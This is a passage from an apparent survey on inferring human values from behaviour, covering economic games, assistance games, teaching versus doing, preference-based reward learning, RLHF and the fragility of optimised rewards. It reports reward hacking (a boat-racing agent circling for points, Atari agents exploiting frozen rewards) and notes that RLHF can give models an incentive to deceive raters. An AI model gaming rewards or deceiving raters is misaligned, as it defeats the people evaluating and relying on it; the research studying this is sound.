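Scrutiny can't be the whole explanation, because many of Bardsley's dictators gave money even though no observer could have known who gave what. Bardsley also mentions an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which people seemed to want to look fair, perhaps to themselves, more than to be fair. Dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the partner, and $5 for each. In another version, they didn't know whether the partner would get $1 or $5, but they could find out for free before choosing. Few asked, and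 most took the $6. Someone who saw only the first version would think dictators cared more about fair outcomes than the second version showed.

The way a game is described can change how people play it. Lee Cronk (2007), in *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, asked Maasai men in Kenya to play a game in which one person sends money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the second person decides how much to send back. Some men heard only the rules, while others also heard the game described in terms of *osotua*, a bond between people who help each other in times of need. Both senders and receivers gave less when they heard the *osotua* description.

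This fits what the bond requires. Partners in *osotua* help each other when one is in need and don't send money in the hope of a return, so a player who isn't in need has little claim on anyone. A program trained only on the amounts would infer that reminding the men of a relationship built on generosity made them less generous.

### Comparing the same people inside and outside the laboratory

Bardsley and List both point out that dictator games are odd compared with ordinary life. Anyone can pick a name from the telephone directory and post that person some cash, but hardly anyone does. People give to relatives, to charities and to someone who asks them face to face. So the amounts people give to strangers in the laboratory are a poor guide to how much they give to strangers elsewhere.

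People who give more than others in the laboratory might still give more than others outside it, which would be enough for many purposes, including comparing groups. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, tested this by observing the same people in several laboratory games and in situations outside the laboratory, and by asking about their past behaviour. Behaviour in the games poorly explained both what people did in those outside situations and what they said they had done in the past.

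This is more direct evidence than the dictator games with taking, because it follows the same people from one setting to another. But the games could still measure kindness. Whether someone helps on a particular afternoon also depends on their mood, how much of a hurry they are in and whether they notice that help is needed, so one act outside the laboratory is a noisy measure of kindness too. Two noisy measures can be only weakly related even if both reflect the same trait. Repeating both measurements would help to show whether the underlying link is weak or noise is hiding a stronger one.

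How people play some games does predict important behaviour outside them. In *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, Dean Karlan (2005) had members of a lending programme in Peru play the trust game and then examined whether they repaid their loans. People who returned more money to their partners were less likely to default. Karlan did not find similar support for using the amount people sent as a measure of trust, perhaps because sending money in the hope of a return can also appeal to people who like to gamble.

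Returning money to a partner and repaying a loan are very similar decisions. In both, someone has trusted the player with money, and the player can honour that trust or keep the money. This similarity probably helps explain why the game worked, and it suggests that designers should start from the behaviour they want to predict and build a choice that resembles it. Sharing onions might predict whether someone holds a door for a stranger better than it predicts how much they give to charity. Oliveira and colleagues have not yet tested either prediction.

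## Demonstrating on purpose, and adding questions and words

Oliveira and colleagues asked people to play their cooking game, not to teach it to anyone. Someone who wants a machine to learn can also choose moves that make a point clearly, correct the machine, judge its attempts and answer its questions. All of this can supply evidence that ordinary play leaves out, as long as the machine interprets it correctly.

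### One reward and two players

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and at each step both receive the same reward,

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*),

where *a*ᴴ is the human's action, *a*ᴿ is the robot's and *θ* stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows *θ*. The robot starts with a prior over the possible values of *θ* and updates it as it watches. Since the robot does well only when the human does, it gains by finding out what the human wants, and the human gains by making that easy. Nobody has to add a separate reward for teaching or learning.

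Because the reward is shared, the robot should also have the fixed aim of getting people what they want, and use what it learns about their reward function to do so. For example, people's behaviour in the morning often shows that they want coffee, and the robot should respond by bringing them a cup. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that installing the inferred reward function in the robot would be undesirable, because the robot would then want coffee for itself.

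The agent that Oliveira and colleagues trained adopts the players' rewards, including the one for having onions in one's own pot. That suited a study of altruism, but a kitchen assistant trained the same way would compete with its owner for onions.

The model assumes that the human knows *θ* and that *θ* never changes. Someone who hasn't decided whether the better-placed cook ought to share has no settled *θ* to communicate. The best pair of strategies also requires the human and the robot to coordinate perfectly beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

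### Why good play can be poor teaching

IRL usually assumes that demonstrators are trying to do the task well. But watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn to make it, because the learner never finds out where the spare supplies are or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the point with a small example. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

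Suppose *θ* is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who considers only her own turn makes two staples. A robot that expects this, and that initially treated all values of *θ* as equally likely, concludes that *θ* is between 0 and 0.5. It acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have concluded, slightly wrongly, that *θ* was exactly 0.5, but it would have taken the right action and made 50 of each, worth 50. She would gain 4.1 on the robot's turn by giving up 0.02 on her own.

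Over both turns, making two staples is worth 92(1 − *θ*) to her, and making one of each is worth 51. So she should make one of each when *θ* is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554).

The researchers then tested a more realistic task, in which a human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot starts from a random square and steers itself for the second half. Each square's reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features. The robot estimated the weights by maximum-entropy IRL. For each of 500 randomly chosen sets of weights, the researchers compared an expert demonstration, which collected as much reward as possible, with an instructive one. The instructive path *τ* maximised

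*θ*·*φ*(*τ*) − *η* ‖*φ*_θ − *φ*(*τ*)‖²,

where *φ*(*τ*) is the path's feature counts, *φ*_θ is the counts that the robot would expect from someone with the true weights, and *η* sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to match them.

In one grid with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where the highest reward was. The instructive path visited both areas. Across all the tests, compared with expert demonstrations, instructive ones reduced the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate, the error in the estimated rewards, and the difference between the behaviour predicted by the estimated rewards and by the true ones (*F* > 962 and *p* < 0.0001 for each). The advantage on the last two measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, perhaps because there was less to teach.

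This is strong evidence that good teaching helps a standard IRL program, but the demonstrations came from an algorithm that used the true weights and the robot's learning method, and most people would know neither.

### How people act when they are showing

People change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) recruited 60 people online to move through a grid with three possible goals. They told one group where the goal was and paid them for reaching it. They asked the other group to show a partner where the goal was, and paid them according to how well the partner did.

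Suppose a person starts in the lower left corner, their goal is in the upper right, and another possible goal is in the lower right. They can go up and then right, or right and then up. Both routes are equally short, but going right first makes it look as if they are heading for the lower goal.

The researchers model this by imagining a teacher who thinks about what an observer would infer:

*P*(show path *j* | *R*) ∝ *P*(observer infers *R* | path *j*)^*α*.

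Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone heading for the upper goal is equally likely to go up or right first, while someone heading for the lower goal goes right first 90% of the time. If these are the only two goals and they are equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees a first step up gives the upper goal a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. After a first step to the right, that probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. A teacher with *α* = 1 therefore goes up first about 70% of the time, and one with a larger *α* does so more often.

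Participants behaved much as the model predicts. Each of the two goals where the route mattered had three trials. People who were showing took the clearer route in 1.82 of the three on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. Those who were showing did this even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

In a second experiment, people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points. White tiles were always safe. Someone who keeps to the white tiles doesn't show whether cyan is dangerous or just out of the way. People who were demonstrating deliberately walked over the safe colours, and many went round in loops. The demonstrators revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

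A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task, still learned the rewards better from the people who were showing. Teaching also didn't lower their scores, because extra steps carried no penalty, and both groups won about the same number of points. In a 60-second cooking round, a player who spent time demonstrating something about sharing would deliver less soup. The algorithm was also told in advance that only the colour of a tile could matter, so the demonstrations didn't have to show which features to consider.

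### Mistaking play for teaching

If people sometimes teach, a machine might learn more by interpreting their actions as lessons, but this can go wrong when they aren't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) investigates whether that mistake is worse than failing to recognize teaching. It calls a person literal if they just pursue the goal and pedagogic if they try to inform the robot. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

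In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on grass or pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot initially considers the two rules equally likely, and then sees someone walk on the pavement.

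| Robot | Probability that grass is allowed |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3 |
| Pedagogic | 0 / (0 + 1) = 0 |

When grass is allowed, a pedagogic robot watching a literal person will be certain half the time that it is forbidden. A literal robot watching a pedagogic person stays needlessly unsure, but it rates the correct answer as more likely.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds in any game where both players receive the same payoff *U*. Writing the person first and the robot second,

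*U*(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ *U*(pedagogic, literal) ≥ *U*(literal, literal) ≥ *U*(literal, pedagogic).

The proof needs only the definitions. No robot does better with a pedagogic person than the pedagogic robot does, which gives the first inequality. A pedagogic person informs a literal robot at least as well as a literal person would, which gives the second. No robot does better with a literal person than the literal robot does, which gives the last. So a robot that wrongly assumes someone is teaching does no better than one that wrongly assumes they aren't.

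They then tested the robots on demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. The pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach, as the theorem predicts. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant.

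Part of the reason may be that some people who try to teach don't do it in the way the model describes. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70.0% of the people who were showing. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

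A more accurate model of the teachers did not help the pedagogic robot either. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a numerical example, adapted here to the kitchen. Generous players share twice and hesitate once, while selfish players hesitate twice and cook four times. The robot correctly models each type as hesitating a third of the time, but it wrongly assumes that the next action is equally likely to come from either type. When it sees someone hesitate, it therefore gives each type a probability of one half, although selfish players made two of the three hesitations. A worse model, in which selfish players hesitate two thirds of the time, would correctly make "selfish" twice as likely as "generous", because its error happens to cancel the robot's mistake about how common the types are.

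Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) report in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that robots do better in larger assistance games when the human teaches and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching. But they computed the two strategies to fit each other. With real people, it seems safer for a machine to assume that they are just doing the task, and for designers to make the machine easier to teach, as Milli and Dragan suggest.

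### Judging clips as well as playing

Even a willing teacher can demonstrate only what they are able to do. Judging someone else's attempt takes less skill. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined the two in nine Atari games. Their program began by copying recordings of an expert player. An annotator then watched pairs of clips from the program's own play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward from these choices, on the assumption that

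*P*(clip 1 is preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards that the network assigns to the clips. This is the Boltzmann rule with two clips as the options. If the totals are 3 and 2, the annotator should prefer the first clip about 73% of the time. The program practised with the learned reward while the annotator went on judging new clips.

Adding comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The program also surpassed the human player in Pong and in Enduro, the racing game in which adversarial IRL had earned few points. The expert was relatively poor at Enduro, and the recordings held the program back there. The program could learn from the comparisons that better driving was possible and preferable, which nobody could have learned from the expert's driving alone. Demonstrations were still valuable in games that need a lot of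 exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the program made no progress from comparisons alone.

Comparisons can also distinguish some rewards that fit the same play equally well. In the earlier example of the returned favour, one reward function rewarded getting the favour back and the other rewarded leaving the onion. Given a clip of each event, an annotator with the first reward function would choose the returned favour, and one with the second would choose the onion clip. This works only if annotators ignore what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Someone who chose the onion clip because a favour would follow would lead the program to the wrong reward.

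Ibarz and colleagues told their annotators to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but the annotators seem to have also favoured clips in which the program appeared to be exploring in particular directions. The resulting rewards had what the researchers call "reward pits", where the program got stuck repeating useless movements.

Most of the experiments used artificial annotators that chose clips by the game's own score. Human annotators gave similar results in most games, a better one in Beamrider, and clearly worse ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The result in Montezuma's Revenge was worse partly because the person marked the program down for dying, which the score does not penalise. Marking it down is an error if the aim is to meet the game's goal, but may be correct if the aim is to learn what the person wants.

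The learned reward also needed continued supervision. When the researchers froze it and trained a new program on it, the program found loopholes in three games, and its predicted reward kept rising while its actual score collapsed. An annotator who was still judging clips could mark such behaviour down as soon as it appeared.

### Tasks without a score

Researchers can use a game's score to check what a program has learned, but many things people want have no score. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) proposed a contest with tasks of this kind in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that teams had to train agents to find a cave, build a scenic waterfall, pen animals without disrupting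 a village, and safely build a village house. The teams received a short English description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. Judges with the same descriptions watched pairs of videos and decided which agent had done better.

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. The table gives the scores of the top three and of the organisers' baseline, adjusted so that an average entry scores about zero.

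| Entry | Approach | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | Hand-written rules, labelled images and imitation | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| obsidian | IRL from the recordings alone | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | Imitation | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Baseline | Behaviour cloning | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

obsidian came a close second overall without any hand-written rules for the tasks, which is decent evidence that IRL can learn something from recordings about goals that are hard to write down. NotYourRL had also tried to learn a reward from comparisons. To save time, the team generated the comparisons automatically, for example by always preferring a human clip to one of the agent's. The learned reward predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. These automatic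 labels contained no new judgement about what makes a waterfall scenic.

The judges made it possible to compare an agent's work with people's understanding of the task. But the ranking doesn't show whether an agent lost because it had learned the wrong goal or because it lacked skill. Lack of skill was clearly a large part of the problem in 2021, since nobody made much progress on the house and even the best agents found caves far less often than people do. Agents have improved a great deal since then. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the organisers' 2022 contest, which was on adapting large pretrained models with human feedback. *BEDD* (2023), which presents a dataset from the project, says that in most other tests of this kind, human feedback isn't critical for working out what the task is.

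### Reading a written reward as evidence

When designers do write a reward, it may not express what they want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent discovered that it could earn bonus points by circling to collect power-ups and never finish the race. Shah, Wang and colleagues argue that a program should treat a written reward as "a potentially flawed source of evidence about what the task designer wants".

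The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The method infers the true reward from the reward the designer wrote, the environment the designer had in mind and a set of reward functions the designer might have meant.

Suppose a designer writes "10 points for each soup" for a kitchen in which every onion belongs to the cook. The machine then moves to a kitchen where the nearest onions belong to the neighbour. The designer may not mind if the machine takes them, or may think that each theft should lose it 20 points. There was nothing to steal in the original kitchen, so both rewards would have led to the same cooking, and the designer had no reason to mention theft. A program that follows the written rule literally will steal the onions, but one that uses inverse reward design treats both rewards as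 possible, so it can take onions from further away or ask.

The method therefore stops the machine from treating an oversight as permission to steal, though it doesn't reveal what the designer thinks about stealing. The survey reports experiments in which the method made undesirable behaviour from badly specified rewards less likely. It still requires somebody to include a penalty for theft among the possible rewards.

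### Learning while helping

Most of these methods collect their evidence before the machine starts to help anyone, but in an assistance game the machine can learn while it helps. Until recently, researchers could solve only tiny examples, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) created a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the person knows the plan of a house, and the person and the assistant both gain 1 point for every correct change to a block and lose 1 for every incorrect one.

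The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that Oliveira and colleagues used. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict rewards and the person's next actions, and uses those predictions to search for helpful actions. They tested both methods with a simulated builder on houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

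| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Proximal policy optimisation, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions that real people needed, and these people rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others. A recording of someone building alone would not contain this correction, because the assistant's mistake prompted it.

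This is impressive progress on inferring which of a vast number of possible goals someone has. But the plan is complete before the game starts and the person can see it throughout, whereas people building their own house often change their minds as the walls go up. The assistant also learns where the blocks should go but not why, so it would have little basis for helping if the player wanted a tent that gave the same comfort.

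### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

When someone's demonstrations vary, a machine may need to ask why. Suppose a person guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop differs from one demonstration to the next. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

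*P*(*τ*) ∝ exp(*β*₁*θ*₁*φ*₁(*τ*) + *β*₂*θ*₂*φ*₂(*τ*) + …).

Here *θ*ᵢ is how much the person cares about a feature and *β*ᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product of the two, so they look the same whether the person didn't care about the feature or didn't pay attention to it.

Their program looks for features that vary more than they would if someone were controlling them. It then identifies the uncertain feature to the person and prompts them for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. To estimate the reward, it uses the new demonstrations for that feature and the original ones for the rest.

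Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: after hearing which feature was in doubt, after watching the robot's current attempt, and with no guidance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 when people heard which feature was in doubt. It fell by 0.016 when they watched the robot's attempt and by 0.018 when they had no guidance.

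The improvement was small and depended heavily on the weighting. When the program weighted all the demonstrations equally, those given after people heard the feature named lowered the quality by 0.017. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly. The question still changed what people did. Most said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas people who had watched the robot's attempt often misidentified the problem. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce the workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it, while another five preferred watching the robot.

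The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the laptop mattered, so the study could not test whether the question would reveal that someone didn't care about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all. Their program also uses a language model to choose which features to ask about, based on what a typical person would consider necessary, so it might never ask someone about an unusual concern.

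In a cooking game, the program might tell players between rounds that it was unsure how to treat the partner's empty pot. Players who hadn't noticed the pot could then respond to it, but others might take the message as a hint to share.

### Whether language-model training is IRL

Developers of AI assistants use both demonstrations and comparisons on a large scale. In the dominant approach, as Laidlaw and colleagues describe it, a language model first learns from a large amount of text, then learns to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning). The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's responses, often by choosing between two of them. A second network learns a reward from their judgements, and the model learns to produce responses that earn a high reward.

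Supervised fine-tuning is imitation learning, so it doesn't estimate what the writers of the example responses were trying to achieve. Fine-tuning a language model with IRL, as Kim and colleagues did in one of their tests, is a different procedure.

RLHF is closer to IRL, since it estimates a reward that would explain people's choices. When those choices are comparisons, it commonly uses the same formula as the Atari experiments. If picking the better of two responses counts as behaviour, this part of the training fits the definition of IRL. But an annotator is judging what a machine has written, usually for a stranger, and loses nothing by preferring one answer to another, whereas someone who leaves an onion for a partner gives something up to pursue an aim of their own. The learned reward is therefore better evidence of what annotators want a machine to do than of what they value in their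 own lives.

Laidlaw and colleagues note that annotators can be fooled into approving of unhelpful responses, which gives a model trained on their ratings an incentive to deceive them. They add that training a model to produce highly rated single responses discourages it from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's actual goal, so a model can increase its reward by asking a good question but not by fooling the user.

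Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games could eventually replace RLHF for language models. In Minecraft, people found the researchers' assistant considerably more helpful than one trained by a version of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. But the researchers had the plan of every house and could count the correct blocks during training. For programming, they suggest that a set of tests could stand in for the plan. It is much harder to think of a substitute for the plan when someone asks a language model for advice about a quarrel with their sister.

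## Whether an inferred reward is a value to act on

Suppose an IRL program has recovered the exact reward function behind someone's play. Designers who want the machine to serve that person, rather than adopt the person's goals, must still decide whether a high reward means that something is good for the person, that the person thinks it right, or neither. Economists have argued about a similar question for decades. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts with choices and treats a preference ordering as only a formal description of them. An economist who says in this sense that a cook prefers sharing is making no claim about the cook's motive.

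### Choosing something without gaining from it

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised this approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In a later essay, "Rational Fools", quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), he distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Commitment, Sen wrote, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Peacock, who has studied how other writers interpret Sen, finds that altruism can count as either, depending on how one defines it.

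Suppose two cooks always share an onion when their partner runs out. One enjoys sharing. The other finds it a chore but thinks whoever is better placed to help should do so. The same reward function fits both cooks, and it counts every gift as a gain for the giver. A machine that used this function to choose their next kitchen would pair each of them with someone who is always short of onions. The first cook would enjoy that, but the second would spend the round doing a duty they would rather have avoided.

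A third cook may pass onions along out of habit after years in restaurant kitchens, and a fourth out of courtesy, because the partner asked and refusing would be rude. Changing the kitchen can reveal some of these differences in motive. If players could put up a screen to hide the partner's half, a cook moved only by sympathy might use it to escape the discomfort, but a committed cook would have no reason to. Even so, the reward function doesn't settle whether the machine should give people what they would choose or what would make them better off, so whoever builds it has to decide.

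### Values that do not fit into one number

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function leaves out most of what makes something a value. A preference ranks one option above another without giving a reason. Concepts such as honesty, humour and health are richer because they both describe a thing and evaluate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each relevant concept, weighs those evaluations against one another as far as possible, and then acts. A reward function records only the outcome of the weighing. So if two cooks with identical rewards learn that the partner has been wasting onions on purpose, the one who shared out of fairness might stop sharing while the one who shared out of kindness might continue.

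The usual form of reward function also handles promises poorly. If a cook has promised a partner the next onion, keeping the onion is a betrayal, but the board looks the same as if nobody had promised anything. A reward that depends only on the board and the next move is therefore the same in both cases. Designers can fix this by adding the promise to the state description, if they think to do so.

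Choices between very different goods are harder to represent with a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to material security without political freedom. The person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equal. If they were equal, an extra $100 for emigrating would decide the choice, and it probably wouldn't. A reward function assigns each option a number, so it must rank one higher or make them equal. A program inferring rewards from the choices of many such people, half of whom emigrated, would assign the two options the same value.

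*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues more broadly against fixing values in any final formal object, whether a reward function or a written constitution. It combines three arguments. David Hume held that facts about what people do can't by themselves entail what anyone ought to do. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, which would mean that no correct weights exist. Spizzirri adds that a capable system changes the world for which its designers specified its values. For example, they may train an assistant to obtain users' explicit consent. If the assistant then becomes very good at winning trust, users may consent to things they would otherwise have refused, and their consent no longer protects them as intended.

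Hume's argument shows that behavioural data need some added normative assumption, as Mindermann and Armstrong had already shown in a different way. It doesn't show that every such assumption is wrong. Berlin's argument is harder to answer, but Spizzirri may draw too strong a conclusion from it. Spizzirri objects that a machine which keeps several values separate must still pick one action, and so ends up weighting the values arbitrarily. But people who can't rank two options also have to pick one, and nobody concludes that they have no values or are acting against them. The argument about a changing world is a good reason to keep revising what the machine has learned. Spizzirri thinks that periodic retraining is not enough and that the system's concepts must change too, but leaves open whether anyone can build such a system. Spizzirri does accept fixed specifications for limited tasks under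 outside monitoring.

The best defence of reward functions is that they only need to be useful summaries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that compact reward functions are valuable, since a list of every comparison a person would make would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. The rewards in Google Maps don't capture why anyone likes a road, but they still improve the directions. This defence works when people can check the results and the machine stays close to the situations in the data. It is weaker when the machine acts alone in situations missing from its users' recorded behaviour.

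### Whose conduct to follow

A summary of a group can be accurate yet describe none of its members. If half the players share nothing and the other half share one onion for every two soups, the average is one onion for every four soups, a rate that no player follows. An assistant that shared at that rate would seem wasteful to the players who share nothing and stingy to the rest. The cooking study fitted one reward function to each of its two groups, so it could not represent such a split within a group. Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current methods of fine-tuning them on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging. Spizzirri points out that averaging annotators' judgments or taking a majority vote suppresses minority values.

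People's conduct also includes their prejudices. Suppose players see their partners' names, and share 20 of every 100 onions with partners whose names are common in their own community but only 10 with everyone else. If *β* is 1, the program infers an extra reward of ln(20/80) − ln(10/90), or about 0.81, for giving to people with familiar names. This describes the play correctly, but a machine acting on it would discriminate. Many of the players might be dismayed to see the figures. If a value is something a person would endorse on reflection, this extra reward doesn't represent a value those players hold. Deleting names from the features would help only if nothing else in the game, such as the partner's avatar, gave the same information.

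There is still a good case for attuning machines to local conduct. If nobody adapts a machine to a community, it will probably carry over the assumptions of whoever produced its training data. Someone who knew nothing about *osotua* would have thought the Maasai men ungenerous for giving less after hearing the word. What people in a place usually do nearly settles some questions, such as whether it is polite there to offer a guest food a second time. It doesn't settle how to treat a neighbour with an unfamiliar name, because a whole community can fall short of its own standards, and some of its members will usually say so.

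Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A kitchen assistant would then leave the neighbour's onions alone if the people in the building had agreed it should, whatever its owner's past moves suggested. This gives the neighbour a say, which a recording of the owner does not. But reaching agreement takes much longer than recording a minute of play, and the loudest people in the building may dominate the negotiation. The assistant could still learn from observation how its owner likes things done within the agreed limits.

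### What a value means and how much it counts

A single reward function combines what counts as serving a value with how much weight a particular agent gives that value. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) separate the two. They call the first the value's grounding, and they assume that everyone in a society shares the groundings while the weights differ between agents.

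The running example is a traveller choosing between two routes, who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. The grounding scores each route's efficiency by travel time and its sustainability by fuel use, and the weights combine the scores.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

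The traveller takes the highway because it saves so much fuel, even though it is slower and efficiency matters more to them. As in the *World of Warcraft* study, the weights also depend on the units.

To learn the groundings, the method needs a list of the relevant values and experts who compare pairs of recorded trajectories on one value at a time, judging which trajectory serves the value better and by how much. If the reward for a value is a weighted sum of *p* features, comparisons among *p* + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough in theory. The experiments used far more, with 10,000 comparisons per value in one task and 7,000 in the other. The method then estimates each agent's weights from its behaviour by deep maximum-entropy IRL, the technique that Oliveira and colleagues used.

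Every agent in the experiments was simulated, and for the second stage the researchers gave the program each agent's exact policy instead of a limited set of recordings. In one task, firefighters balanced professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). The estimated weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones, and the learned functions ranked more than 99% of random pairs of trajectories correctly.

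The other task used part of Shanghai's road network and three values. The program reproduced the drivers' routes but got some of their weights wrong. One driver's weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the program estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Fast roads also tended to save fuel, so choosing them for speed looked partly like concern for the environment. The mistake hardly matters for giving this driver directions in the same city, but it would matter if a machine used the estimates to choose the driver's next car.

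Separating the two stages partly addresses the problem of prejudice, because people can discuss what counts as fair without treating anyone's conduct as the definition. But the assumption of shared groundings is least plausible where cultures differ, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge. One group of cooks might think it fair for each to keep the onions they fetch, while another might think it fair for both to end up with the same amount of soup. If the experts had the second idea in mind, the program would rate the first group as caring less about fairness. The model also excludes agents who want to work against a value, so it cannot represent spite. The researchers say the main thing still missing is real data on sequences of decisions.

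### Optimising a slightly wrong reward

An error in a learned reward that makes no difference in play can become serious when a machine pursues that reward further than any player could. Suppose a player has time to share at most four onions in a round, and the true value of *n* shared onions to that player is 2*n* − 0.1*n*², because spare onions eventually get in the partner's way. A learned reward of 1.7 per onion is within 0.4 of the true value for up to four onions. If a faster machine shares 40, the learned reward is 68, but the true value is −80. The true value is highest at 10 onions, which is more than any player had time to share.

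In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) work out when a machine can pass a test of closeness to human values and still cause the worst possible result. They call the machine's value function catastrophic if the expected value to people falls to its minimum as the machine's optimisation power grows without limit, whatever optimisation method it uses. In one of their examples, a machine controls two railway switches and agrees with people about three of the four possible outcomes.

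| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

One model of optimisation that the researchers use makes the probability of each outcome proportional to its starting probability times exp(*k* × the machine's value for it). This has the same form as Boltzmann rationality, with *k*, the machine's optimising power, in place of *β*. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the results are:

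| *k* | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

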